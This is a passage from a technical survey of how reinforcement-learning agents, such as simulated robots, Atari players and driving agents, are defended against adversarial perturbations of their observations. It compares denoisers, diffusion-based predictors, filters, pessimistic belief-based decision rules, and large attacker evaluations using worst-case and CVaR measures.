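They also train the denoiser with a penalty like the one in SA regularisation, which applies when an attack changes the action the policy chooses from the cleaned observation. The policy stays fixed, so only the denoiser adapts.

The tests also included two attacks that the denoiser was not trained on. One was the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues. In the other, a planner looks for a harmful sequence of actions and the attacker steers the agent towards it. The table shows the lowest return under any of the four attacks. ATLA also uses PPO, while TD3 is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

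| Robot | PPO, undefended | PPO, defended | TD3, undefended | TD3, defended | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 2,615 | 267 | 2,219 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 1,393 | 187 | 4,005 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 3,765 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −351 | 1,042 | −893 | 2,137 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 1,695 | 420 | 4,042 | 2,719 |

The defence helped every agent and also worked against the two unfamiliar attacks. After cleaning, the average error in the readings was about the same for these as for the two attacks used in training. Under the attack on the preferred action, the error was 15% to 41% of the attack budget. The remaining error probably does less harm than an attack of the same size, because the attacker no longer controls its direction.

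Xiong and colleagues describe their results as comparable to ATLA's, because the defended agents did better in 5 of 10 comparisons. Four of those five are TD3 agents, and on HalfCheetah, for example, the defended TD3 agent had a clean return of 8,935 against ATLA's 6,294. Among PPO agents, the defence beat ATLA only on Hopper. The attackers in the table also didn't know about the detector and denoiser, whereas an ATLA agent has no separate defence for an attacker to overlook. (Xiong and colleagues ran a further test with adaptive attackers, with mixed results.)

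### Diffusion models as predictors

Predictions are harder to use when the agent has to rely on them continuously. If a model estimates the current state from its own earlier estimates, its errors carry into later ones. As an invented example, suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and carries over 110% of the previous error. After 20 steps, the error is 0.57. If only half of the previous error carries over, the error never exceeds 0.02. Yang and Xu consider simple prediction networks unsuitable for the MuJoCo robots because of this feedback.

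Their method, the diffusion model-based predictor or DMBP, uses the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from data in small steps. An image generator starts from pure noise, but DMBP starts from the observation the agent has received, on the assumption that it is the true state plus a moderate amount of noise. Three things guide the model as it removes the noise:

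$$\hat{s}_t \sim p_\theta\big(\cdot \,\big|\, \tilde{s}_t,\; a_{t-1},\; \hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is the received observation, $a_{t-1}$ the last action, and $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_{t-1}$ the earlier cleaned states. The program does this 50 times in parallel and gives the policy the average. There is no detector, so the policy always acts on the cleaned state.

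To keep errors from building up, Yang and Xu train the model on sequences of several consecutive steps, using its own cleaned states as input instead of the true ones. In a test on Hopper, a model trained the usual way, one step at a time, accumulated severe errors, and the problem got worse as training went on. Longer sequences helped up to about six steps.

The same predictor was added to five offline learning algorithms. The table shows results for two of them on Hopper, trained on data from a moderately skilled agent, with a budget of 0.10. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

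| Disturbance | CQL | CQL with DMBP | Diffusion QL | Diffusion QL with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | | 95.7 | |
| Uniform random noise | 66.3 | 95.9 | 33.9 | 94.9 |
| Largest change of action | 32.1 | 88.9 | 9.9 | 38.3 |
| Lowest estimated value | 84.6 | 87.5 | 51.2 | 62.5 |

DMBP removed nearly all the damage from random noise. Its benefit varied much more under the adversarial attacks, shown in the last two rows. With expert training data and a budget of 0.05, DMBP even lowered the score of RORL, an offline algorithm with its own smoothness penalty, from 79.8 to 59.4 under the attack on estimated value.

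These attacks were also weak. The attacker drew 20 random observations within the budget and used the one that was worst for the agent. To make the test fair, Yang and Xu let it choose after DMBP had cleaned all 20, so the attack took the defence into account, but it never followed a gradient. If an agent's output were a linear function of 17 equally weighted inputs, the worst of 20 uniform samples would shift it only about a quarter as much as a gradient attack would. The results are therefore better evidence about faulty sensors than about a determined attacker.

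DMBP can also help when faulty sensors leave some readings missing altogether, by filling them in from the remaining readings and past data. Agents trained on the medium-quality data lost little of their score with up to five readings missing, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports two practical limits of DMBP. It performs worse when simply plugged into another system, because it relies on knowing the true initial state, and its users must set the number of noise-removal steps by hand for each size and type of noise. The paper reports the best results from a range of settings tried during testing, but a defender can't pick settings this way when the attacker chooses the disturbance. Attackers can use diffusion models too, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations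 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses them for defence in another way, by combining the cleaned input with a cautious choice of action.

### Recovering only what matters

DMBP is meant to restore every reading, including those that have no effect on what the agent should do. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaDiff, a method designed to recover only the causal state, meaning the parts of the state that affect future rewards.

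CaDiff first uses a recurrent network to turn the noisy, incomplete observations into a rough estimate of the causal state. A diffusion model then cleans this estimate, guided by the previous causal state and the last action. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, which treats its training data as clean, CaDiff treats the data as already containing $\delta$ steps of noise, and removes more noise than it adds in training. A bisimulation metric determines what to keep by measuring how much two situations differ in the rewards and next states that follow from each action. If two sets of readings always lead to the same rewards and the same future, the distance between them is zero and the agent can treat them as one.

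Li, Shan and colleagues train CaDiff's policy together with the rest of the system, using the SAC algorithm, so CaDiff is not an add-on for a finished agent. They tested it on simulated Ant, Hopper and Walker robots that observed only positions or only velocities, with Gaussian noise in both the observations and the rewards.

Across the six tasks, CaDiff's returns were at least 14% higher than plain SAC's and at least 29% higher than DMBP's, so plain SAC did better than DMBP on at least one task. The gain also depends on the noise level. When the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, CaDiff's best return stayed at about 790 on Ant with positions, but fell from 214 to 24 on Hopper with positions and from 285 to 34 on Walker with positions. One CaDiff update took about 210 milliseconds, compared with 87 for DMBP and 25 for SAC.

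These experiments tested CaDiff only against the kind of noise it assumes, not against an attacker, who could violate that assumption. The approach could still, in principle, make attacks harder, because changes to irrelevant readings would no longer reach the policy.

### Filters that use only the current observation

The simplest way to estimate the true input is to use only the current observation. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, pass each observation through three filters and give the policy the average of their outputs. The first adds a little random noise to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder trained on 5,000 normal observations. The third uses principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which normal observations vary and drops the rest.

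The agent was a DQN driving in simulated traffic, and each observation consisted of 25 numbers. It drove on a motorway and in merging traffic, while FGSM altered every observation.

| Condition | Motorway reward | Motorway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, best single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
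| FGSM, average of three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

Surprisingly, the average did much better than any single filter. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter makes up for failures of the others. Suppose, for example, that an attack raises a reading by 0.09. The noise filter leaves this error in place, the autoencoder overcorrects and outputs a reading 0.06 too low, and the third filter leaves it 0.03 too high. The average is then only 0.02 too high. Mohan and colleagues did not test pairs of filters or measure each filter's errors, so their explanation is a guess.

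The attack was also the easiest kind to filter, because FGSM took a single step computed on the policy without the filters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested other simple filters on their Dreamer agents. Against static attacks, image compression and a median filter recovered part of the lost performance, more than added noise did. Much of this benefit disappeared once the attacker took the filters into account. Filtering helped most in a task where a robot arm slides a plate, which remains recognisable in a blurred image, and least in pole balancing, where the agent needs to see a thin line precisely.

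### Watching the reward instead of the input

A careful attacker might show an agent a series of false observations that are each plausible given the last. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) raises this as a weakness of visual foresight. The paper's method, the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy, monitors for unexpected rewards instead, on the assumption that the attacker can alter observations but not the reward signal.

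The agent has two policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them. The master policy doesn't receive the observation. It receives only an estimate of the advantage for each policy, which in its simplest form is

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage is close to zero on average when things go as expected. Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 10 from its current state. If it receives 1 and now expects a discounted 9, the advantage is 0. If it receives nothing and expects only 7, the advantage is −3, and a run of such results is a reason to switch policies. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to show the agent observations that make it expect an equally bad reward, which Havens and colleagues think would be very hard to compute. The reward can also settle cases that observations can't. In the three-state circle,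 an agent that always observes S1 can check whether it is really there by moving, because moving gives a reward of 1 only in S1.

The method is meant for agents that keep learning while attacks start and stop. Separate policies keep experience gathered under attack from distorting what the agent has learned about normal conditions. Suppose a state is worth 10 without attacks and 0 under constant attack, an attack begins after a clean step with probability 0.1, and it ends after an attacked step with probability 0.3. A quarter of all steps are under attack, so an agent with a single value estimate learns a value of 7.5. In the analysis by Havens and colleagues, an estimate used only after a clean step is 9. This assumes that the master policy always knows which condition the agent is in.

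In practice, the agent detects an attack only after acting on the manipulated input. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that it has to experience an unexpected reward before it can detect the attack, and that it may need long periods under attack before it learns to recognise one.

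## Does the protection come from training or from the decision rule at test time?

Adversarial training and robustness regularisation change what an agent learns, but the trained agent then chooses actions in the usual way. The maximin rule of Lütjens and colleagues keeps the learned values but changes how the agent chooses an action. It matters which approach gives more protection, because training is done once, while a cautious rule adds computation to every decision.

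*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, a 2024 paper by Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, combines a training method with a test-time decision rule. The agent tracks the states it might really be in, chooses the action whose worst value over those states is highest, and uses the same worst-case value as its learning target. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues, including Sun and Zheng, tested the parts separately.

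### Keeping track of where the agent might be

If the agent knows the attack budget, it knows that the true state lies in $B(\hat{s})$, the set of states within the budget of its observation. Its earlier observations and actions rule out many of these states. Let $M_t$, the belief, be the set of states the agent might be in just before an observation arrives. The agent first filters this set:

$$M'_t = M_t \cap B(\hat{s}_t)$$

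It then applies the maximin rule to the states that remain:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M'_t} Q(m,a)$$

After acting, it propagates the set by collecting every state that could follow:

$$M_{t+1} = \{\, s' : p(s'|m,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } m \in M'_t \,\}$$

If the agent has the right budget and the right transition rule, the true state never drops out of the set.

In an invented example, an agent moves on a grid with three rows and four columns. Gold lies at the right-hand end of the middle row and a bomb in the second cell of the bottom row. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the gold, −10 for reaching the bomb and −1 for every other step. Reaching the gold or the bomb ends the episode. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Rewards are not discounted.

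The agent knows it starts in the left-hand column. It is in the bottom cell, but the attacker is allowed to report a neighbouring cell and shows it the middle one. All three cells in the column are consistent with that observation. The table gives the clean value of each action in each cell.

| Action | Top cell | Middle cell | Bottom cell | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 8 | −10 | −10 |
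| Up | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Down | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

A greedy agent trusts the observation, goes right and hits the bomb. An agent using the maximin rule avoids going right, but the rule rates the other three actions equally. If the agent goes up, it must then be in the top or the middle cell, where going right is worth at least 7 and every other action might be worth only 6. It therefore goes right, and from there it reaches the gold whatever the attacker shows it.

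Without a memory, the agent would have to consider the bottom cell again each time the attacker showed it the middle one, and it could keep pushing against the top wall forever.

Memory doesn't help if the agent breaks the tie by going left. It stays in place, learns nothing, and faces the same choice at the next step. The rule allows this because the value of 6 is calculated as if the agent will know its position from the next step on, so wasting a step seems to do little harm. An agent can get stuck this way even without an attack.

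### The worst case as a learning target

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The pessimistic version replaces the value of the next state with its maximin value:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a')$$

Here $M$ is the set of states the agent might be in after the step. During training, a simulated attacker shows the agent whichever observation leads to the action with the lowest true value. Sun and Zheng consider this an advantage over SA regularisation and WocaR-RL, whose agents choose actions from true observations in training but from false ones when attacked.

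Sun and Zheng's method lacks a theoretical guarantee that ordinary Q-learning has. Ordinary Q-learning converges because its update is a contraction. Applying the update to two different sets of estimates reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Sun and Zheng show that this can fail for a basic form of their method, in which the target is the value, at the true next state, of the action that the attacked agent would take there. In their example, every action leads to state $s_2$, and the attacker may show any of three states. The table gives two possible sets of estimates.

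| Action | First estimates for $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | Worst | Second estimates for $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 12, 11, 3 | 3 | 4, 2, −2 | −2 |
| $a_2$ | 12, 10, 2 | 2 | 4, 0, −1 | −1 |
| $a_3$ | 12, 8, 1 | 1 | 4, 1, −3 | −3 |

The largest difference between the two sets is 10, for $a_2$ in $s_2$. The maximin rule picks $a_1$ under the first set and $a_2$ under the second. In $s_2$, $a_1$ has a value of 11 under the first set and $a_2$ has a value of 0 under the second, so after the update the sets differ by $11\gamma$, which is more than 10 if $\gamma$ is above 10/11. Learning may still converge in practice, but the usual convergence proof no longer works.

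The example doesn't apply directly to the target $y$, which would use the worst values themselves, 3 and −1. These differ by only 4, and for a fixed set of candidate states such an update does contract. But the belief depends on earlier observations, which depend on the attacker and the agent's current values, so the usual proof doesn't cover this version either.

Sun and Zheng prove a limit on how far the attacked agent can fall below the best performance possible without an attack, provided that rewards and transitions change smoothly from state to state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 19,900 times a number that grows with the attack budget and the number of states, so it is too loose to be of much use in assessing a real agent.

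### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Intersecting sets of states is impractical when each state is an image. Sun and Zheng instead use the fact that most attacked images could never occur in the game. A white bar in Pong, for example, always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 can give the bar's pixels any brightness from 221 to 251.

Sun and Zheng train a diffusion model on frames from 30 clean episodes. As in DMBP, the model starts from what the agent has received and removes noise in a limited number of steps. It does this four times, and the four cleaned frames form the belief without being averaged. The agent then picks the action whose lowest value across these frames is highest. Sun and Zheng also clean the true frames during training, so that the agent learns from the kind of image it will later act on.

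This step uses no history and can only remove changes that look like noise. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the defence fails badly when an attacker changes what the picture shows.

In a continuous grid world, a false position looks just like a true one, so Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses at the true position from past observations and actions. The agent earns 200 for finding the gold, loses 50 at the bomb and 1 per step, and moves 0.5 units at a time. The table compares average returns without an attack and under the director-and-actor attack. The attack budget was 0.5 in the grid world and 15/255 in the Atari games.

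| Task | DQN | SA regularisation | WocaR-RL | Belief-enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, clean | 156.5 | 20.8 | −63 | 163 |
| Grid world, attacked | −35.9 | −67.8 | −63.2 | 177.2 |
| Pong, clean | 21 | 21 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Pong, attacked | −21 | −20 | −21 | 19.3 |
| Freeway, clean | 34 | 30 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Freeway, attacked | 0 | 0 | 21.6 | 28.8 |

These are large gains, though each figure is an average over only ten episodes. The grid world is also a poor test of the two regularised agents, because they had not learned the task properly even without an attacker. In Freeway, WocaR-RL scored 21.6 by moving forward regardless of what it observed.

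Sun and Zheng describe the diffusion defence as independent of the attack budget, and the same Atari policy, trained at a budget of 1/255, withstood attacks at 15/255. However, they used 30 noise-removal steps against the larger budget and 10 against the smaller ones. A defender would not know which number to choose, although in their tests extra steps took more time but did not lower the return.

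They also tested parts of the method alone. In the grid world under PGD, the maximin rule without history scored −71 and an ordinary DQN acting on a single guess at the true state scored 45.7, so neither part was enough to match the full method's 176. In Pong, the maximin rule alone scored −21, the diffusion model with an ordinary DQN scored 18.8, and the full method scored 19.3, so cleaning the image accounted for nearly all of the full method's performance. None of these tests shows whether pessimistic training was necessary, because the agents without the maximin rule also had ordinary training.

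### Swapping the learned values and the test rule

Earlier work had shown that the maximin rule can help an agent with ordinary training. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) extended the method of Lütjens and colleagues to more tasks. Their DQN agent could balance a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps. An attack with a budget of 0.075 cut this to 105, and the maximin rule with an assumed budget of 0.1 restored it to 200.

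In Everett and colleagues' Pong experiment, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels, and the agent considered every position the ball might have been moved from. The rule worked best when the assumed attack budget was close to the real one. When they set it much too high in a simulation with pedestrians, the agent ran away from the other pedestrian and never reached its goal. They didn't train any agent pessimistically, so they couldn't tell whether doing so would have added protection.

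To separate the effect of training from that of the decision rule at test time, Venkatesh and colleagues used a second training method, PB-GT ("pessimistic behaviour, greedy target"). The agent gathers its experience under attack and acts by the maximin rule, but it learns with the ordinary Q-learning target. They then tested both the pessimistic and the greedy-target values with each decision rule.

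The main test used a 5-by-5 grid with the same rewards as the worked example. The attacker could report the true cell or one next to it, and an episode ended after 1,000 steps if the agent had found neither gold nor bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the whole training process with 500 random seeds. They also trained 21 attackers: three against each of the four combinations, three against ordinary Q-learning, and six more against the two maximin agents. Those six could see the agent's belief as well as its true position.

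In the table, "own attackers" is the average return under the three attackers trained against that kind of agent. For the maximin agents, these are the attackers that could see the belief. "Worst case" is the average across seeds of each seed's lowest return over all 21 attackers and the clean episodes.

| Learned values | Test rule | Clean | Own attackers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
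| Greedy-target | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Greedy-target | Maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −435 | −744 |

The maximin rule had a better worst case than the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic values and on 76.4% with the greedy-target values. Among agents that used the maximin rule, those with the pessimistic values did better than those with the greedy-target values on 65.4% of seeds. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the decision rule used at test time and that the pessimistic target adds a smaller amount.

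The averages on this grid are less one-sided. With greedy-target values, switching from the greedy rule to the maximin rule improves the worst case by 102 points. Switching to pessimistic values as well improves it by another 104. Under the greedy rule, however, pessimistic values do slightly worse than greedy-target ones. Pessimistic training therefore helped only agents that also acted pessimistically, and it helped them about as much as the maximin rule had on its own. When each agent faced its own attacker, the maximin rule gave agents with greedy-target values no gain, although the attackers they faced under that rule were better informed than those the greedy agents faced.

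The fully pessimistic agent's average return was −159 against attackers without access to the belief, but −435 against those with access. Sun and Zheng had left the design of an attacker with this access as an open problem. Kaplowitz and colleagues explain how one might work. It can misreport a state in which a wrong action does little harm, because the confusion makes later states harder to identify.

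### A cautious agent with no attacker

The fully pessimistic agent did worse in clean episodes than against its own attackers. Its average clean return was −687, compared with about 7 for an ordinary agent, and on 268 of the 500 seeds the clean episodes alone were its worst case. On 50 seeds examined more closely, 69.7% of the clean episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

With the greedy rule, the same learned values gave a median clean return of 7.09, so on most seeds they still led the agent to the gold and were not the main problem. But even without an attack, the belief contained an average of 3.64 cells when the agent chose its action, and on such a small grid some of these were often next to the bomb. The agent probably got stuck much like the one that kept walking into the wall, since delay seems to reduce the return only slightly if the values are based on the assumption that the uncertainty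 will disappear.

Under attack, the average fell to 2.53 cells. A false observation can give the agent more information than a true one. In the worked example, an agent in the middle cell can't rule out the bottom cell if it observes the middle cell, but it can if the attacker shows it the top cell.

Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the loss is so large because one cell is a big budget on a 5-by-5 grid. They didn't test a larger grid, but their continuous version supports the idea, since clean returns fell only slightly there with a budget of 0.25, half the length of a step. The next table gives the results of the swap on five seeds against two attackers. One searched 32 possible observations at each step for the most harmful one, and the other was learned.

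| Learned values | Test rule | Clean | Search attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-target | Greedy | 4.62 | −17.01 | −17.63 |
| Greedy-target | Maximin | 4.41 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.42 | −15.44 | −15.05 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 2.85 | 0.82 | −0.07 |

Here the test rule accounts for essentially all the protection, and pessimistic training adds no measurable benefit.

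Results from CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 500, point the same way. Random noise lowered the average return of ordinary DQN agents to 291, and a search attack lowered it to 300. When Venkatesh and colleagues added the maximin rule without changing any weights, the agents scored 500 in both tests. Agents with both pessimistic training and the maximin rule scored 484 and 459, so the training gave no visible advantage, though it changed only the last layer of the network and the test used only five seeds. The rule was less effective when the attack added the worst constant error to the pole's angle and speed. On two seeds, the average return was 429 at a budget of 0.05 but only 140 at 0.1.

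### The quality of the belief

In both continuous tasks, the program calculated the belief from the true equations of motion, so the belief always contained the true state. The rule was much less useful without such a belief. On the continuous grid, agents trained and tested with the maximin rule but no history scored −26 under the search attack, worse than ordinary agents, which scored −21. On CartPole, applying the rule to random points around the observation gave 287 under noise, no better than acting greedily.

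Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a learned belief on CartPole, similar to the one Sun and Zheng had used successfully in their grid world. The resulting agent scored only 132 without an attack and 11 against its own attackers, while an ordinary agent scored 113 against its own. Safeguards at test time can easily do harm, and Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) likewise found in *RoAd-RL* that some common input filters lowered returns more than the attacks they were meant to stop.

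The experiment provides only limited evidence about training in general. Greedy-target agents performed about as well under attack as ordinary ones, as expected. Their updates use the true state and the ordinary target, so with enough experience they should learn the same values as an agent that was never attacked. Agents in alternating training learn from the altered observations instead. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test alternating training, SA regularisation or WocaR-RL.

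They also didn't test image inputs or policy-gradient agents such as PPO, which have no action values for the rule to use directly. Everett and colleagues describe a version for policy networks with a fixed list of actions, in which the agent compares the lowest score the network could give each action, but they didn't test it. For images, Sun and Zheng's Pong results suggest that a good reconstruction of the input may matter more than either pessimistic training or the maximin rule.

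Where the rule provides the protection, the agent has to compute it at every decision. This took 6.8 times as long as an ordinary decision on the small grid, 2.3 times on the continuous one and about 34 times on CartPole, though even that was only about a millisecond. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief is still large or the best actions have similar values, and acting greedily otherwise. This might also prevent some of the loss in clean episodes, but they have not tried it.

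## Do the defences hold against an attacker tuned to each of them?

The lowest return measured in an experiment is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, which can be much lower. When Liang and colleagues tested an agent trained on Walker2d with SA regularisation, its return was 3,808 under Robust Sarsa and 2,908 under the older learned attacker, but only 1,042 under the director-and-actor attack. On Ant, the director-and-actor attack lowered the return from 2,511 to −1,296.

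Weak attackers can also lead researchers to rank defences wrongly. Suppose two agents with different defences both have a true worst-case return of 1,000. A researcher tunes an attacker on the first agent, lowers its return to 1,100, and reuses the same settings on the second. The attacker learns badly there, and the second agent still gets 3,000. The second defence looks almost three times as robust as the first, but only because the attacker learned less well against it.

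### Six defences against 2,328 attackers each

The most thorough test of this problem is in the September 2026 paper that introduced Advis, the method that estimates worst-case returns by reweighting ordinary training runs. Andam and colleagues trained agents with six methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, giving each method 2 million training steps and the same small network, with two layers of 64 neurons.

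They then attacked each finished agent with 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. Of the 2,328, 1,296 used the director-and-actor attack, 600 were learned attackers of the older type and 432 used Robust Sarsa. Attackers of the same type differed in settings such as learning rates and how much they explored. The published search ranges contain 776 combinations of settings, so the researchers apparently trained three attackers with each. The first two types trained for 2 million steps, as long as the agents did, and every attack then ran for 1,000 episodes.

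The test took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or 1,382 per agent, equivalent to 58 days on a single processor for each agent. Training on HalfCheetah took less than five hours, even with the slowest method. The table lists each agent's clean return, then its lowest average return under any attacker.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
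| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case result on all three robots, but it still lost 40% of its clean return on Hopper and more than half on Walker2d. Each of the other five defences lost about two thirds or more of its clean return on at least two robots. RADIAL lost almost nothing on HalfCheetah but five sixths of its return on Walker2d, so a defence's result on one robot is a poor guide to its result on another.

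The most damaging attack also differed between the two sets of tests. In the tests Liang and colleagues reported in 2022, the director-and-actor attack did the most damage in 21 of 24 combinations of agent and robot. In the 2026 tests, it did the most damage in only 1 of 18. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, was strongest in 10, and the older learned attacker in 7. The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d scored 3,737 under the director-and-actor attack, which it had trained against, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

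Tuning may explain part of this reversal, since Liang and colleagues used 30 Robust Sarsa attackers and Andam and colleagues used 432. The newer code also computes the last step of the director-and-actor attack differently from the original, which may have weakened the attack. Either way, testing with only the attack with the best reputation would have made most of these agents look more robust than they were.

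Even the best defence depended on the attack budget it was trained for. Under Robust Sarsa, the Advis agent on Walker2d scored 3,190 at a budget of 0.05, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1.

### Settings that work on one defence and fail on another

Researchers could avoid most of this work if the same few attack settings were strong against every defence. To check, Andam and colleagues ran the 432 settings of the director-and-actor attack against all six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 22 share 4 settings, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. Two lists drawn at random would share about one setting.

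The similarities were low, probably because each agent gives a learned attacker a different learning problem, and a learning rate that suits one may be useless for another. Some of the disagreement could also be chance, because two runs with the same settings can produce attackers of different strength. Comparing the lists from repeated runs against one defence would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

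Trying a few random attack settings on each defence takes less computation than a full search. Andam and colleagues tested this approach with Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents, using samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None of the samples produced a stronger attack than the full search, though the larger ones came closer. Small samples can miss the most damaging settings. If 1% of settings produce a really damaging attacker, a random sample of 30 misses all of them 74% of the time, and a sample of 200 misses them 13% of the time.

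### Why the average attacker is the wrong one to look at

Researchers who test an agent against thousands of attackers have to summarise thousands of scores. The mean and the median can favour an agent that does well against most attackers but collapses against a few. When Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 attackers, such an agent ranked first on both measures, ahead of one that never collapsed.

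They recommend measures that look at the worst results. The simplest is the lowest return. Another is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. For a share $\alpha$ of the attackers, it is the average return under the most harmful ones:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n$$

Here $n$ is the number of attackers, $R_{(1)}$ is the lowest return, $R_{(2)}$ is the second lowest, and so on. The table compares two invented agents, each tested against five attackers. At $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is the average of the two lowest returns, which for agent A is (200 + 4,500) / 2 = 2,350.

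| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | CVaR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 4,500, 4,600, 4,700, 4,800 | 3,760 | 4,600 | 200 | 2,350 |
| B | 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,300, 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 3,050 |

Agent A has the better mean and median, but B is safer against an attacker who can find the setting that leaves A with 200. The two agents tie at 3,100 when $\alpha = 0.6$, and A is ahead at 0.8. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how much weight to give rare disasters.

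It made a difference in the real test too. On Walker2d, Advis had a higher CVaR than SA regularisation up to $\alpha = 0.02$, which covers roughly the 47 strongest attackers. Above that, SA regularisation was ahead, although its lowest return was only 401. Its worst failures evidently came from a small share of the attackers, so a test with 30 attackers might well have missed them.

CVaR over a set of attackers depends on how many weak ones the researcher includes. Suppose we add five attackers to agent A's test, each of which leaves it with a return of 4,800. At $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR now covers four scores and rises from 2,350 to 3,500, although the agent is just as vulnerable as before and its lowest return hasn't changed. CVaR is useful for comparing agents that faced the same attackers, but a published value means little without the list of settings used to compute it.

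### How far to trust the ranking

Andam and colleagues rank their own method first, and several of their choices affect that ranking. They rewrote all the earlier methods in a new code library and ran each one without add-ons to isolate what it contributes. But the best results originally reported for ATLA came from agents with memory and the SA penalty, and WocaR-RL includes a version of that penalty in its published design.

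In a companion paper, Andam and colleagues used the same number of attackers against WocaR-RL and RADIAL agents trained with the SA penalty restored. The next table compares the worst returns with those Liang and colleagues reported in 2022.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL, 2022 report | 4,269 | 2,390 | 2,722 |
| WocaR-RL alone, 2026 | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty, 2026 | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
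| RADIAL, 2022 report | 2,674 | 1,439 | 1,395 |
| RADIAL alone, 2026 | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty, 2026 | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Advis, 2026 | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

With the penalty, both older methods beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and Advis stays ahead only on Hopper. The score of −89 therefore shows that WocaR-RL fails without the penalty, at least in this code, not that tuned attackers broke the method as designed. In their own tests, Liang and colleagues had found instead that removing the penalty did some harm but that the worst-case policy loss contributed most. They used a network with memory and about 100 attackers of each learned type, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

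The companion paper also gives a theoretical reason why the penalties work well together. For a policy $\pi$ and the same policy under the best attack, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, it proves that

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^{\pi}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}\right]$$

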